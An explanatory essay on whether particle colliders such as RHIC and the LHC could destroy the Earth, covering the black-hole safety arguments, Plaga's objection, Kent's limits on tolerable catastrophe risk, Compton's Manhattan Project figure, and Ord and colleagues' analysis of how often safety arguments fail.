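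They also argued more generally that microscopic black holes should decay. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from quarks and gluons has only the conserved quantities those particles already had, so nothing should stop it from turning back into similar particles. For such a black hole to last, either this principle or the accepted theory of gravity near black holes would have to be wrong.

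Even then, most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Physicists have measured well how charged objects lose energy to the matter around them, and this loss does not depend on what is inside the object. The Earth could stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass below about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop one with a mass well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make such black holes, billions of them would already have built up in the Earth and the Sun, yet both still exist.

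This argument assumes that the black holes keep their charge. In a process called the Schwinger mechanism, an intense electric field creates pairs of oppositely charged particles out of empty space. A black hole could become neutral by absorbing the particles whose charge was opposite to its own. The mechanism is closely related to Hawking radiation, so a theory without evaporation would probably lack it too. However, the pairs form outside the black hole's horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, whereas evaporation involves the horizon itself. Some unknown feature of horizons might therefore prevent evaporation but still let the black hole lose its charge. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happened, but they could not strictly rule it out.

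### How fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow

A stable, neutral black hole trapped in the Earth would first swallow nuclei one at a time as it moved past them. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow into it from all sides, and its growth rate would depend on the density of that matter and the speed of sound in it. Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that made growth as fast as possible in the Earth and as slow as possible in stars. For the Earth, they treated the interior as a frictionless fluid and assumed that the black hole absorbed the whole of every nucleus it caught.

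The results depend on the number of dimensions because gravity is unusually strong only at distances shorter than the width of the extra dimensions. When there are more extra dimensions, each is narrower, so a black hole's growth depends on ordinary, weak gravity sooner. The totals in the table include the familiar three dimensions of space and one of time.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to grow in the Earth | Longest survival of a white dwarf | Longest time to consume a neutron star |
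|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (specially curved) | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years | About 50 years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years | About 50 years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | About 80 million years | About 50 years |
| 8 or more | Over 100 billion years | No limit, as the heaviest may pass through | About 10 million years |

With seven or more dimensions, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter in the five billion or so years the Sun has left. With eight or more, it would still weigh less than a million tonnes after about 100 billion years. With five or six, Giddings and Mangano could not rely on slow growth, so they used evidence from white dwarfs instead.

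A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole in the five- and six-dimensional cases. Cosmic rays would leave more than 5,000 black holes in a suitable white dwarf within ten million years, even if the rays were all iron nuclei. A strong magnetic field would drain the rays' energy before they reached the star, so the argument works only for white dwarfs with weak fields. Giddings and Mangano listed eight such stars, with roughly the Sun's mass or more and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. If the dangerous black holes existed, they should have destroyed these stars long ago.

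Black holes would grow too slowly in the Earth to matter unless the unusually strong gravity extended beyond about 20 nanometres, and the survival of white dwarfs rules out dangerous growth if it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The two arguments overlap between those distances, which leaves some margin for error.

Neutron stars, which are far denser still, provide extra evidence. Their magnetic fields block most cosmic rays, but many have a companion star. Cosmic rays could strike the companion and make neutral black holes, some of which would fly into the neutron star. This evidence is less secure because it requires either enough protons among the highest-energy cosmic rays or energetic neutrinos that nobody had yet detected. But it mainly concerns cases with eight or more dimensions, where it is needed least because black holes would grow extremely slowly in the Earth anyway.

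Foulsham (2008) reported in *UCSB Professor's Paper on Safety of Large Hadron Collider* that the peer-reviewed journal *Physical Review D* had accepted the analysis. Mangano co-wrote both the analysis and the CERN review, so the review was not an independent check. The successive arguments only partly protect against a mistake in any one of them, because some share assumptions. For instance, an error in the theory of horizons could undermine both the claim that black holes evaporate and the claim that they keep their charge.

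### Plaga's objection

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate normally and black holes that never evaporate. In August 2008, Plaga proposed an intermediate case in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first, then more strongly as it gains mass. Eventually its radiation would push back on the matter falling in, and the black hole would settle at a size where it absorbed and radiated energy at the same rate.

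In Plaga's example this happens at a mass of about one kilogram. The black hole would then give off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun, for longer than the Sun will last. Near the surface, this would be like a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. But a similar black hole in a white dwarf would give off about 10,000 times less power than the star itself loses as heat, and it would never consume the star. The survival of white dwarfs would therefore not be evidence against such black holes.

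Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes* (2008) that the power output Plaga had calculated for his black hole was too high by a factor of 10²³. In the standard theory, a black hole's radiation depends on its radius, and one with the radius in Plaga's example, about 10⁻⁵ centimetres, would emit only a tenth of a millionth of a watt. They argued that he had used a formula relating radiation to mass in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime, where a black hole of the same mass would be at least 10¹⁵ times smaller. The formula greatly increased the radiation that his scenario was supposed to weaken.

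Plaga answered in a revised version that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms and that the critics had simply assumed the standard theory. His answer doesn't explain why a model of suppressed radiation should produce 10²³ times the standard amount at the same radius, so the critics' argument seems stronger on this point.

Casadio, Harms and a third author then argued against catastrophic growth themselves, in a paper covered by Scientific American's *Worries about LHC black hole resurface*. Plaga accepted their calculation for the values they had chosen but objected to those values. He estimated that growth could become catastrophic if the extra dimension was curved on a scale above about 15 micrometres, and experiments had excluded only scales above 44. By 2016 the experimental limit had fallen to 37 micrometres, according to Sokolov and Pshirkov's *Possibility of hypothetical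 stable micro black hole production*. Measurements of gravity had therefore still not excluded scales between about 15 and 37 micrometres.

Plaga raised another objection, which the 2008 reply did not address. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with at least three times the Planck energy, because the theory becomes unreliable below that. Plaga pointed out that lighter ones might still form. If these interacted with matter less than expected, they might pass through white dwarfs, and in six dimensions a reduction of less than tenfold could be enough. This is a gap in the white-dwarf argument, although it matters only if black holes lose their charge and do not evaporate.

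He proposed three modest precautions for CERN: raise the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, analyse a much larger share of the collisions, and stop the machine if the detectors showed signs of a long-lived black hole. He did not estimate a probability of disaster.

### What the LHC has found

Theorists once predicted that the LHC might make as many as one black hole per second. As of 2024, searches there had found neither black holes nor large extra dimensions, according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024). This is good evidence against black holes that evaporate, since each would burst into many particles at once, but weaker evidence against stable, neutral ones, which would produce no such burst.

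Other LHC searches help with those. When particles lose energy into extra dimensions, some of the energy in a collision seems to vanish. By 2016, searches had found no such losses, which implied that the Planck energy was above 3.5 TeV. If a black hole needs at least three times the Planck energy, as Giddings and Mangano assumed, the lightest would be above 10 TeV, close to the limit of what the LHC can make. Sokolov and Pshirkov used a threshold of five times the Planck energy, which would make black holes too heavy for the LHC to produce. Neither threshold settles Plaga's worry about lighter objects that the theory does not describe well.

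### What changes at 100 TeV

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching the new collider would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, 50 times as much as matching the LHC. Cosmic rays with that much energy are a few thousand times rarer, and the new collider would also make more collisions than the LHC. By a rough version of CERN's count, cosmic rays hitting the Earth over its history have produced as many collisions as only about ten of the new collider's experimental programmes, compared with a hundred thousand for the LHC. Cosmic rays hitting stars have still produced the equivalent of an enormous number of programmes, but those collisions are evidence of safety only if stars can stop the black holes.

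Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the LHC analysis for a machine of this energy. With more than six dimensions, black holes would still grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the Solar System. They concentrated on six dimensions rather than five because the five-dimensional case required fine-tuning and gave similar results.

Charged black holes remained excluded because white dwarfs would stop them at any energy. White dwarfs would have captured at least one even if protons made up only about 1.5 in 100,000 of the relevant cosmic rays, and the observed proportion is much higher.

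The evidence on neutral black holes was incomplete. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that a white dwarf would have stopped at least one such black hole over a billion years only if the Planck energy was below 7.3 TeV. Above that energy, the black holes would interact too weakly to stop, but a 100 TeV collider could still make them up to a Planck energy of nearly 14 TeV. In that range, the survival of white dwarfs is not evidence of safety. By their formulas, such a black hole would need at least two million years to consume the Earth, a long time for people but a short one compared with the Earth's remaining life.

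They called this gap a "loophole" and suggested that better cosmic-ray data could close it. Neutrinos carry no charge, so a neutron star's magnetic field would not keep them out, and those above 100,000 TeV could make black holes on its surface. As of 2016, the most energetic cosmic neutrino detected had less than a tenth of that energy.

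## How small a chance of destroying the Earth did Kent think tolerable?

None of the collider reviewers said what probability of disaster would be too high. Kent thought that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He tried to answer this for RHIC by comparing the published bounds on the probability of disaster with the risks that society tolerates elsewhere. The one earlier limit he discussed came from the Manhattan Project.

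### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked some colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, told the story in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

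The story reached the public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton, she wrote, would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.)

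Buck's account contains both an estimate of the risk and a risk tolerance. The estimate has no basis in the physics. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the hot air lost energy as radiation. In a secret 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses were always greater, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. Their "safety factor" was the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability, and Kent found no way to derive a probability from the report. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but they did not put a number on it.

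Bethe (1946) explained the conclusion to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. The centre of a star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the main fusion reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. He judged the bombs "safe by enormous margins". When Compton's three-in-a-million figure resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". He had been less absolute before a Senate committee. Time reported him as saying there that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but neither statement supports a figure as exact as Compton's.

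Compton may really have set the limit, even though the estimate was not genuine. Kent argued that Compton would have corrected Buck if she had misreported him, because her story made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. AI Impacts points out that Compton lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. But Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, even wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. When Kent put the question to Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", which at least allows that Compton said it. Compton's failure to correct a Sunday supplement is weak evidence, and the limit is best treated as reported rather than established.

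If Compton did set this limit, he was accepting a risk he believed was real, whereas the collider physicists offered only upper bounds on the risk. He was also deciding in wartime, when he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI Impacts calculates that his limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion. Buck also quotes him as saying that Nazi rule would be better than taking a chance on ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such chance.

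### "A comfortable margin of error"

The first assessments of RHIC presented their risk bounds confidently. Dar and colleagues called theirs, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the yearly risk were at the bound, the yearly risks would add up to 1 over that period, so the bound would be consistent with almost certain destruction at some point. Kent told them of the mistake in January 2000.

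In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers described the bound from Dar and colleagues as a hundred million times below the value that RHIC's safety required. Kent noted that a bound a hundred million times higher would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. The reviewers also wrote that their own Case II and Case III bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth.

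After Kent objected, the reviewers withdrew the judgement. In the second version they removed the reassuring descriptions and left open what limit was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. He was less satisfied with the laboratory, whose website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

The withdrawn phrase is poor evidence of how much risk the reviewers would have tolerated. If Kent was right that they had misread their own statistics, they thought they had ruled out a disaster much more firmly than they had, and never knowingly accepted a one in 10,000 chance of it.

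### Treating a bound as if it were the risk

Kent proposed judging whether a bound on the risk is low enough by asking whether we would still go ahead if we knew the true risk was equal to the bound. If we would not, the bound alone is not sufficient reassurance.

The test does not assume that the risk is that high, and Kent stressed that it would be exactly zero if current theory was right. He judged only whether the evidence from the Moon and the stars was enough by itself to show that RHIC was safe, as both groups had at first suggested. If it had been, nobody would have needed to decide how far to trust the theoretical arguments. Kent did not assess those arguments, and he did not conclude that the collider was too dangerous to run.

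To apply the test, he converted the bounds into expected deaths, using a world population of 6 billion. The main bound from Dar and colleagues gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120,

and the weakest of the revised Brookhaven bounds gives

10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60,000.

The journal version of Kent's paper gave twice the correct value for that last probability, an error he corrected in 2015. The same multiplication for all three Brookhaven cases shows how much risk the reviewers originally called comfortable.

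| Brookhaven bound | First version | Expected deaths allowed | Revised version | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Case II | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Case III | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

Kent then asked readers to imagine that RHIC was certain to kill a known number of people. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill exactly 120, and he argued that a risk equal to the bound would be at least as unacceptable.

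A negligible risk has to meet a stricter standard than an acceptable one. Nobody would call an experiment's risk negligible if it was certain to cause one death, so the expected deaths must be well below one. The probability of disaster over the whole project must therefore be well below one in 6 billion, which Kent gives as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the revised Case I bound is below this figure. It still allows about an eighth of an expected death, and Kent did not think that was obviously small enough.

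### Is a tiny chance of killing everyone as bad as 120 certain deaths?

Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and co-wrote the Dar paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, because most people ignore a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of death. A collider with that chance of destroying the Earth would be about as dangerous to any one person as shark attacks are to an American in a given year.

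Kent defended the multiplication with two premises from risk analysis. One is risk aversion, the principle that a gamble is worth no more than the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If outcome *xᵢ* has probability *pᵢ* and value *V*(*xᵢ*), then

*V*(gamble) ≤ Σ *pᵢV*(*xᵢ*).

People act on this principle when they buy insurance, even though they know the insurer expects to profit. Deaths have negative value, so a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least 2 × 10⁻⁸ times as bad as killing everyone.

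The other premise is that the harm of deaths rises at least in proportion to their number. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing all six billion people on Earth amounts to 120 expected deaths. A risk equal to the Dar bound is therefore at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

The comparison works even for someone who is neutral about risk, and any risk aversion makes the acceptable probability smaller. To reject it, one would have to prefer a small chance of killing everyone to a certain loss equal to the expected number of deaths. Some people may prefer this, since the collider would probably kill nobody, while the alternative is 120 certain deaths. But a regulator who consistently preferred small chances of large accidents would allow more deaths over many decisions. This argument applies less directly to extinction, because nobody would be left to make later decisions, but that doesn't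 make the gamble more attractive.

The cost per death should be higher in an extinction than in an ordinary accident, unless everything else that would be lost has no value. Kent lists the death of every other species and the destruction of nearly all human culture, apart from a few spacecraft and fading radio signals. One could argue that each death matters slightly less if everyone dies, because nobody is left to grieve, but these other losses should outweigh that.

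Posner, an American judge who wrote a 2004 book on catastrophic risks, was also unconvinced by the collider bounds. Kapusta reports that Posner said an annual probability of less than one in 5 million might be too high compared with other potential disasters. That figure matches the most pessimistic bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁶, spread over ten years.

### From radioactive waste to 10⁻¹⁵ per year

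Kent wanted a firmer basis than guesses about how many certain deaths the public would accept, so he turned to existing UK rules for disposing of solid radioactive waste. Under a 1992 statement by the National Radiological Protection Board, the risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site had to stay below 10⁻⁵ per year, and operators had to keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The Board set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for harm from improbable natural events.

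These limits apply to the "critical group", the people whose habits or location put them most at risk. The group usually has between a few and a few hundred members. Kent reasoned that an accident of the kind covered would typically kill fewer than ten of them. He therefore took the policy to mean that a risk above 10⁻⁶ per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the equivalent limit for killing 6 billion people is

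10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Kent required the risk to be well below even this limit. A risk at the limit would mean about six expected deaths in a million years. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the limit allows a total probability of destruction of 10⁻¹⁴. The main bound from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher than that, and the strictest Brookhaven bound is 2,000 times higher.

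Kent's verdict on the bounds does not depend on the precise figure of 10⁻¹⁵, which changes with how one reads the rule. Assuming that an accident would kill 300 members of a critical group, rather than five, would make the limit 60 times higher. Starting from the Board's upper figure of 10⁻⁵ would raise it by another factor of ten, to about 5 × 10⁻¹³ per year. Even then, RHIC's total risk over ten years could be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹², and the strictest Brookhaven bound is four times that.

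Kent's limit depends on making the tolerable probability smaller as the number of potential victims grows. A regulator could instead limit the risk to each person, regardless of how many people face it. Applied that way, the 10⁻⁶ figure would allow a machine a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, or 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's limit is a billion times stricter because he treats the harm as proportional to the number of deaths. His approach seems better for extinction, since it would be strange to tolerate the same probability for an accident that kills five people and one that kills everybody. But the Board never made that judgement about extinction. Kent described 10⁻¹⁵ as necessary for consistency with established policy, but it is more accurately an extrapolation from a rule for local accidents.

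### Counting people who have not been born

The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ covers only people now alive. To include future generations, Kent made a deliberately crude estimate of how many lives would be lost if the Earth were destroyed today. He supposed that humanity could survive for the billion years of life that the planet has left, with a steady population of 10 billion and a quality of life at least as good as today's. If each person lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

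10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷.

This is about 10⁷ times the present population, so Kent divided the earlier limit by 10⁷ and got 10⁻²² per year. He argued that longer lifespans would not change the answer much, because a 700-year life could be counted as seven 100-year lives. He ignored the possibility that people might settle other planets, which would increase the total.

AI Impacts calls this estimate highly conservative and cites an analysis that puts the number of future people between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴. In Kent's calculation, the lower number would give a limit of about 10⁻¹⁸ per year, and the higher about 10⁻⁵⁹. A limit that can vary by a factor of 10⁴¹ is hard to use as a regulatory standard, even if the reasoning behind it is sound. The range does support the more modest conclusion that anyone who counts future lives equally should want a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵.

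Kent could see no good reason to prefer an unknown person alive now to an unknown person in the future. He also thought lives have value largely because they form part of a continuing human history. In support, he again cited the radioactive-waste rules, which require at least as much protection for people at any time in the future as for people today.

That support is limited, because the waste rules protect future people from harm on the assumption that they will exist, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing. Someone could accept a duty not to poison our descendants without accepting a duty to ensure that we have any. Kent recognised this difficulty and asked who is harmed if future generations never exist. He answered that those possible people are harmed, and that we are too because we would lose our successors, but he admitted that either answer raises problems.

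Kent also suggested comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so someone who thinks the first disaster is far worse must value the future that the survivors would make possible. People who don't think it is far worse will probably reject the 10⁻²² limit. Kent did not claim to know which view most people hold.

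None of the strangelet bounds for RHIC comes close to either of Kent's limits. The bound on vacuum decay meets both, since even its weaker version is only 2 × 10⁻²⁷ per year. Kent still thought physicists should reconsider whether such results were adequate.

### Would such strict limits stop progress?

Kent expected several objections. One was that he had counted the harm of a catastrophe without weighing the benefits of the research, and he conceded that this was partly fair. Another was that his limits are utopian, because a society that applied them consistently would have to give up many activities besides colliders, and life might become unliveable.

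He thought this too pessimistic. Regulators already use limits of 10⁻⁶ quite widely, and he saw no obvious reason why careful work could not make specific catastrophe risks many orders of magnitude smaller. For RHIC, for example, he thought further theoretical research, perhaps with a cautious set of early experiments to test the new physics before the full programme, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on its risk. If a strict policy later proved impossible to apply, society could reconsider it, but he wanted to see specific examples before abandoning it.

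RHIC's later measurements partly support Kent by strengthening some of the assumptions behind the bounds. But its direct search for strangelets came nowhere near 10⁻¹⁵, and cautious early experiments would have carried some risk if the danger was real. Kent also acknowledged at the start of his paper that it may be very hard, or even impossible, to justify enough confidence that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. His reply therefore shows that physicists could have done better, but not that they could have met his limits. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen.

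Another objection is that people care about more than preserving life. Many enjoy dangerous sports and other risky pleasures, and perhaps humanity as a whole should likewise refuse to let very small risks spoil its existence. Kent called this arguable. He replied that risk policy is based on counting lives because the value of preserving life is more widely shared and more strongly held than most others, and that there is no consensus on an alternative. The comparison with individuals is also imperfect, because a mountaineer chooses her own risk, whereas physicists at a collider would be choosing one for everybody.

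### The asteroid test

The objection Kent discussed at greatest length is that a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. A more careful version compares it only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid, and stricter versions require the new risk to be much smaller.

The largest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well appears to be the impact of a big asteroid. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per year. Such an impact would very likely cause mass extinctions, plausibly including our own. Because humans might survive, he put the natural extinction risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per year. The asteroid test uses the lower figure, so a man-made extinction risk passes if it is below about 10⁻⁹ per year.

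People involved in policy at both CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the published bounds, but only some of the bounds pass it. Spread over ten years, the main bound from Dar and colleagues is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, twice the test's limit of 10⁻⁹. The strictest Brookhaven bound is 1/500 of the limit, and the weakest is 1,000 times the limit. The test is also much more lenient than Kent's own limits. For 6 billion people, a risk of 10⁻⁹ per year amounts to six expected deaths a year, a million times as many as his limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would allow.

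Kent did not see why one distressing risk should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, mostly of natural causes, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that these deaths hardly affected the total. He added that asteroids are a poor example of an unavoidable danger, because people were already seriously considering ways to deflect them or reduce the harm. If governments did reduce the asteroid risk, the test would require every man-made risk to fall with it.

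The test also has a problem when more than one activity relies on it. A thousand projects could each pass with an extinction risk just below that of asteroids, yet together be nearly a thousand times as likely as asteroids to cause extinction. The version that compares new risks with all existing ones, including nuclear war, is even worse, because it allows more risk as the world becomes more dangerous.

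The asteroid comparison helps people grasp how small a probability is. Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted some form of it as a test of acceptable risk, while equally thoughtful people considered it irrational. He did not claim to have refuted the test, but he argued that nobody could legitimately use it to justify a risk of catastrophe unless there was clearly something close to a consensus behind it.

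## What if the safety argument itself is wrong?

Brookhaven's bound on vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻²⁷ per year or less, is 50,000 times below the strictest of Kent's limits, 10⁻²². But the physicists who calculated it might have relied on a wrong theory, left out something important or made an arithmetic error. The chance of such a mistake may be small, but it is certainly larger than 10⁻²⁷. Kent had said much the same about individual assumptions in the strangelet bounds. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed the point as a formula that applies to any estimate of a very improbable disaster.

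### A probability with a condition attached

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors reached that figure by an argument, and the figure is correct only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true, whereas the public wants to know P(X), the probability of X given everything that might be wrong. Probability theory connects the two:

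P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

P(not A) is the probability of argument failure, and P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument has failed. Ord and colleagues supposed that the report looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. They also supposed that a catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and again chose one in a thousand. The total is then

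10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been unsound, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

The same reasoning applies to reports that call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with the fear of igniting the atmosphere. "Impossible" means that P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, is zero. The overall probability, P(X), can still be above zero because the argument may be mistaken.

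A flaw in a safety argument could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, as well as higher. When the reported risk is 30%, the error could be large in either direction. But a reported risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, so almost any doubt about the argument raises the total. The correction also matters only when the reported risk is tiny. Adding one in 100,000 to a 10% risk makes no practical difference, but adding it to a risk of one in 100,000 doubles it.

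### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues split an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations made with the model. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path, even though it is not strictly correct. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

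P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A model built on a bad theory will usually be bad too, so the probability that the model is sound depends on whether the theory is. The arithmetic can be right or wrong regardless of the theory.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present temperature, and got between 20 and 40 million years. The accepted figure today is about 4.5 billion. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth. Nobody knew then that radioactivity existed, so a colleague could have checked every line of his work without finding the problem.

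At the Castle Bravo nuclear test on 1 March 1954, American bomb designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the tritium supplied extra fuel for fusion. Ord and colleagues call this reaction "decay", which is not quite right, since lithium-7 is stable. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers made this mistake even though they knew the stakes, which is a reason not to assume that physicists will be careful enough when the stakes are high.

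NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced figures in imperial units, and NASA's software read them as metric. Such errors are easiest to make when different groups carry out different steps, as in most large scientific projects.

### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues concluded that their figure of one in 1,000 for argument failure was, if anything, optimistic, especially since many flawed papers are never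 retracted.

Retractions of biomedical papers are only indirect evidence of how often collider safety arguments are wrong. "Probing the Improbable" grants that the "hard sciences" might make fewer mistakes. About 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors, and some of the others were for misconduct, which is a different problem. A collider safety review also has far more hostile readers than an ordinary medical paper, so someone is more likely to find a mistake, though perhaps not before the collider starts running.

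Ord and colleagues used hospital data to estimate how often people make calculation errors. Across several studies, staff typically made some error in about 5% of the drug doses they gave, and between 15% and 40% of those errors were in the size of the dose. This means about 1 or 2 in every 100 doses were the wrong size, even though such a mistake can kill. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues guessed that they make one error per thousand simple calculations. They also cited a survey of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors.

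The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applied these figures to the LHC's safety assessment, arguing that it had something like a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of being in error. The higher figure rests on a misreading, because the survey found errors in 11% of individual results, not in one in 10 articles as Johnson reports. More importantly, a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. Ord and colleagues' own paper has at least two slips, "decay" and the name Mars Climate *Observer* for the lost spacecraft, and neither affects their case. Errors in scientific papers are therefore much more common than failed arguments, and nobody has measured how often the arguments in safety reviews fail.

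The collider physicists' own record is more relevant, although it is short. Dar and colleagues misread their bound when they said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, and Kent printed one of the Brookhaven bounds at twice its value. Johnson describes a more serious engineering failure, in which one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a 2007 test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the unit, said his staff were "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the problem.

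The safety argument has also had to change. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energy needed to make a black hole. In 2001, two groups of theorists showed that the LHC could under certain assumptions. CERN's 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, but a pioneer of the theory that they evaporate questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned an analysis that would hold even if they did not. A handful of arguments is too few to give a failure rate, but after the 1999 argument failed within about two years, it is hard to assume the rate is as low as one in 10,000.

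### What the formula requires of the colliders

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the Dar paper's bound on the strangelet risk. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error in the model or the calculation, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The paper's bound for ten years of running RHIC was 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 150,000 times smaller than 0.3%. But the 0.3% is only the chance of a mistake, and it has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster if a mistake was made. For the product to stay below the published bound, that chance of disaster would have to be under about 7 in a million. Some mistakes would make a bound too cautious instead of too low. The figure of one in 10,000 per step is an illustration, and Ord and colleagues offered no evidence for it beyond the general error rates.

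CERN published no probability of disaster for the LHC, so there was nothing to correct. Ord and colleagues instead asked what one would have to believe for the machine to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total probability of

1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

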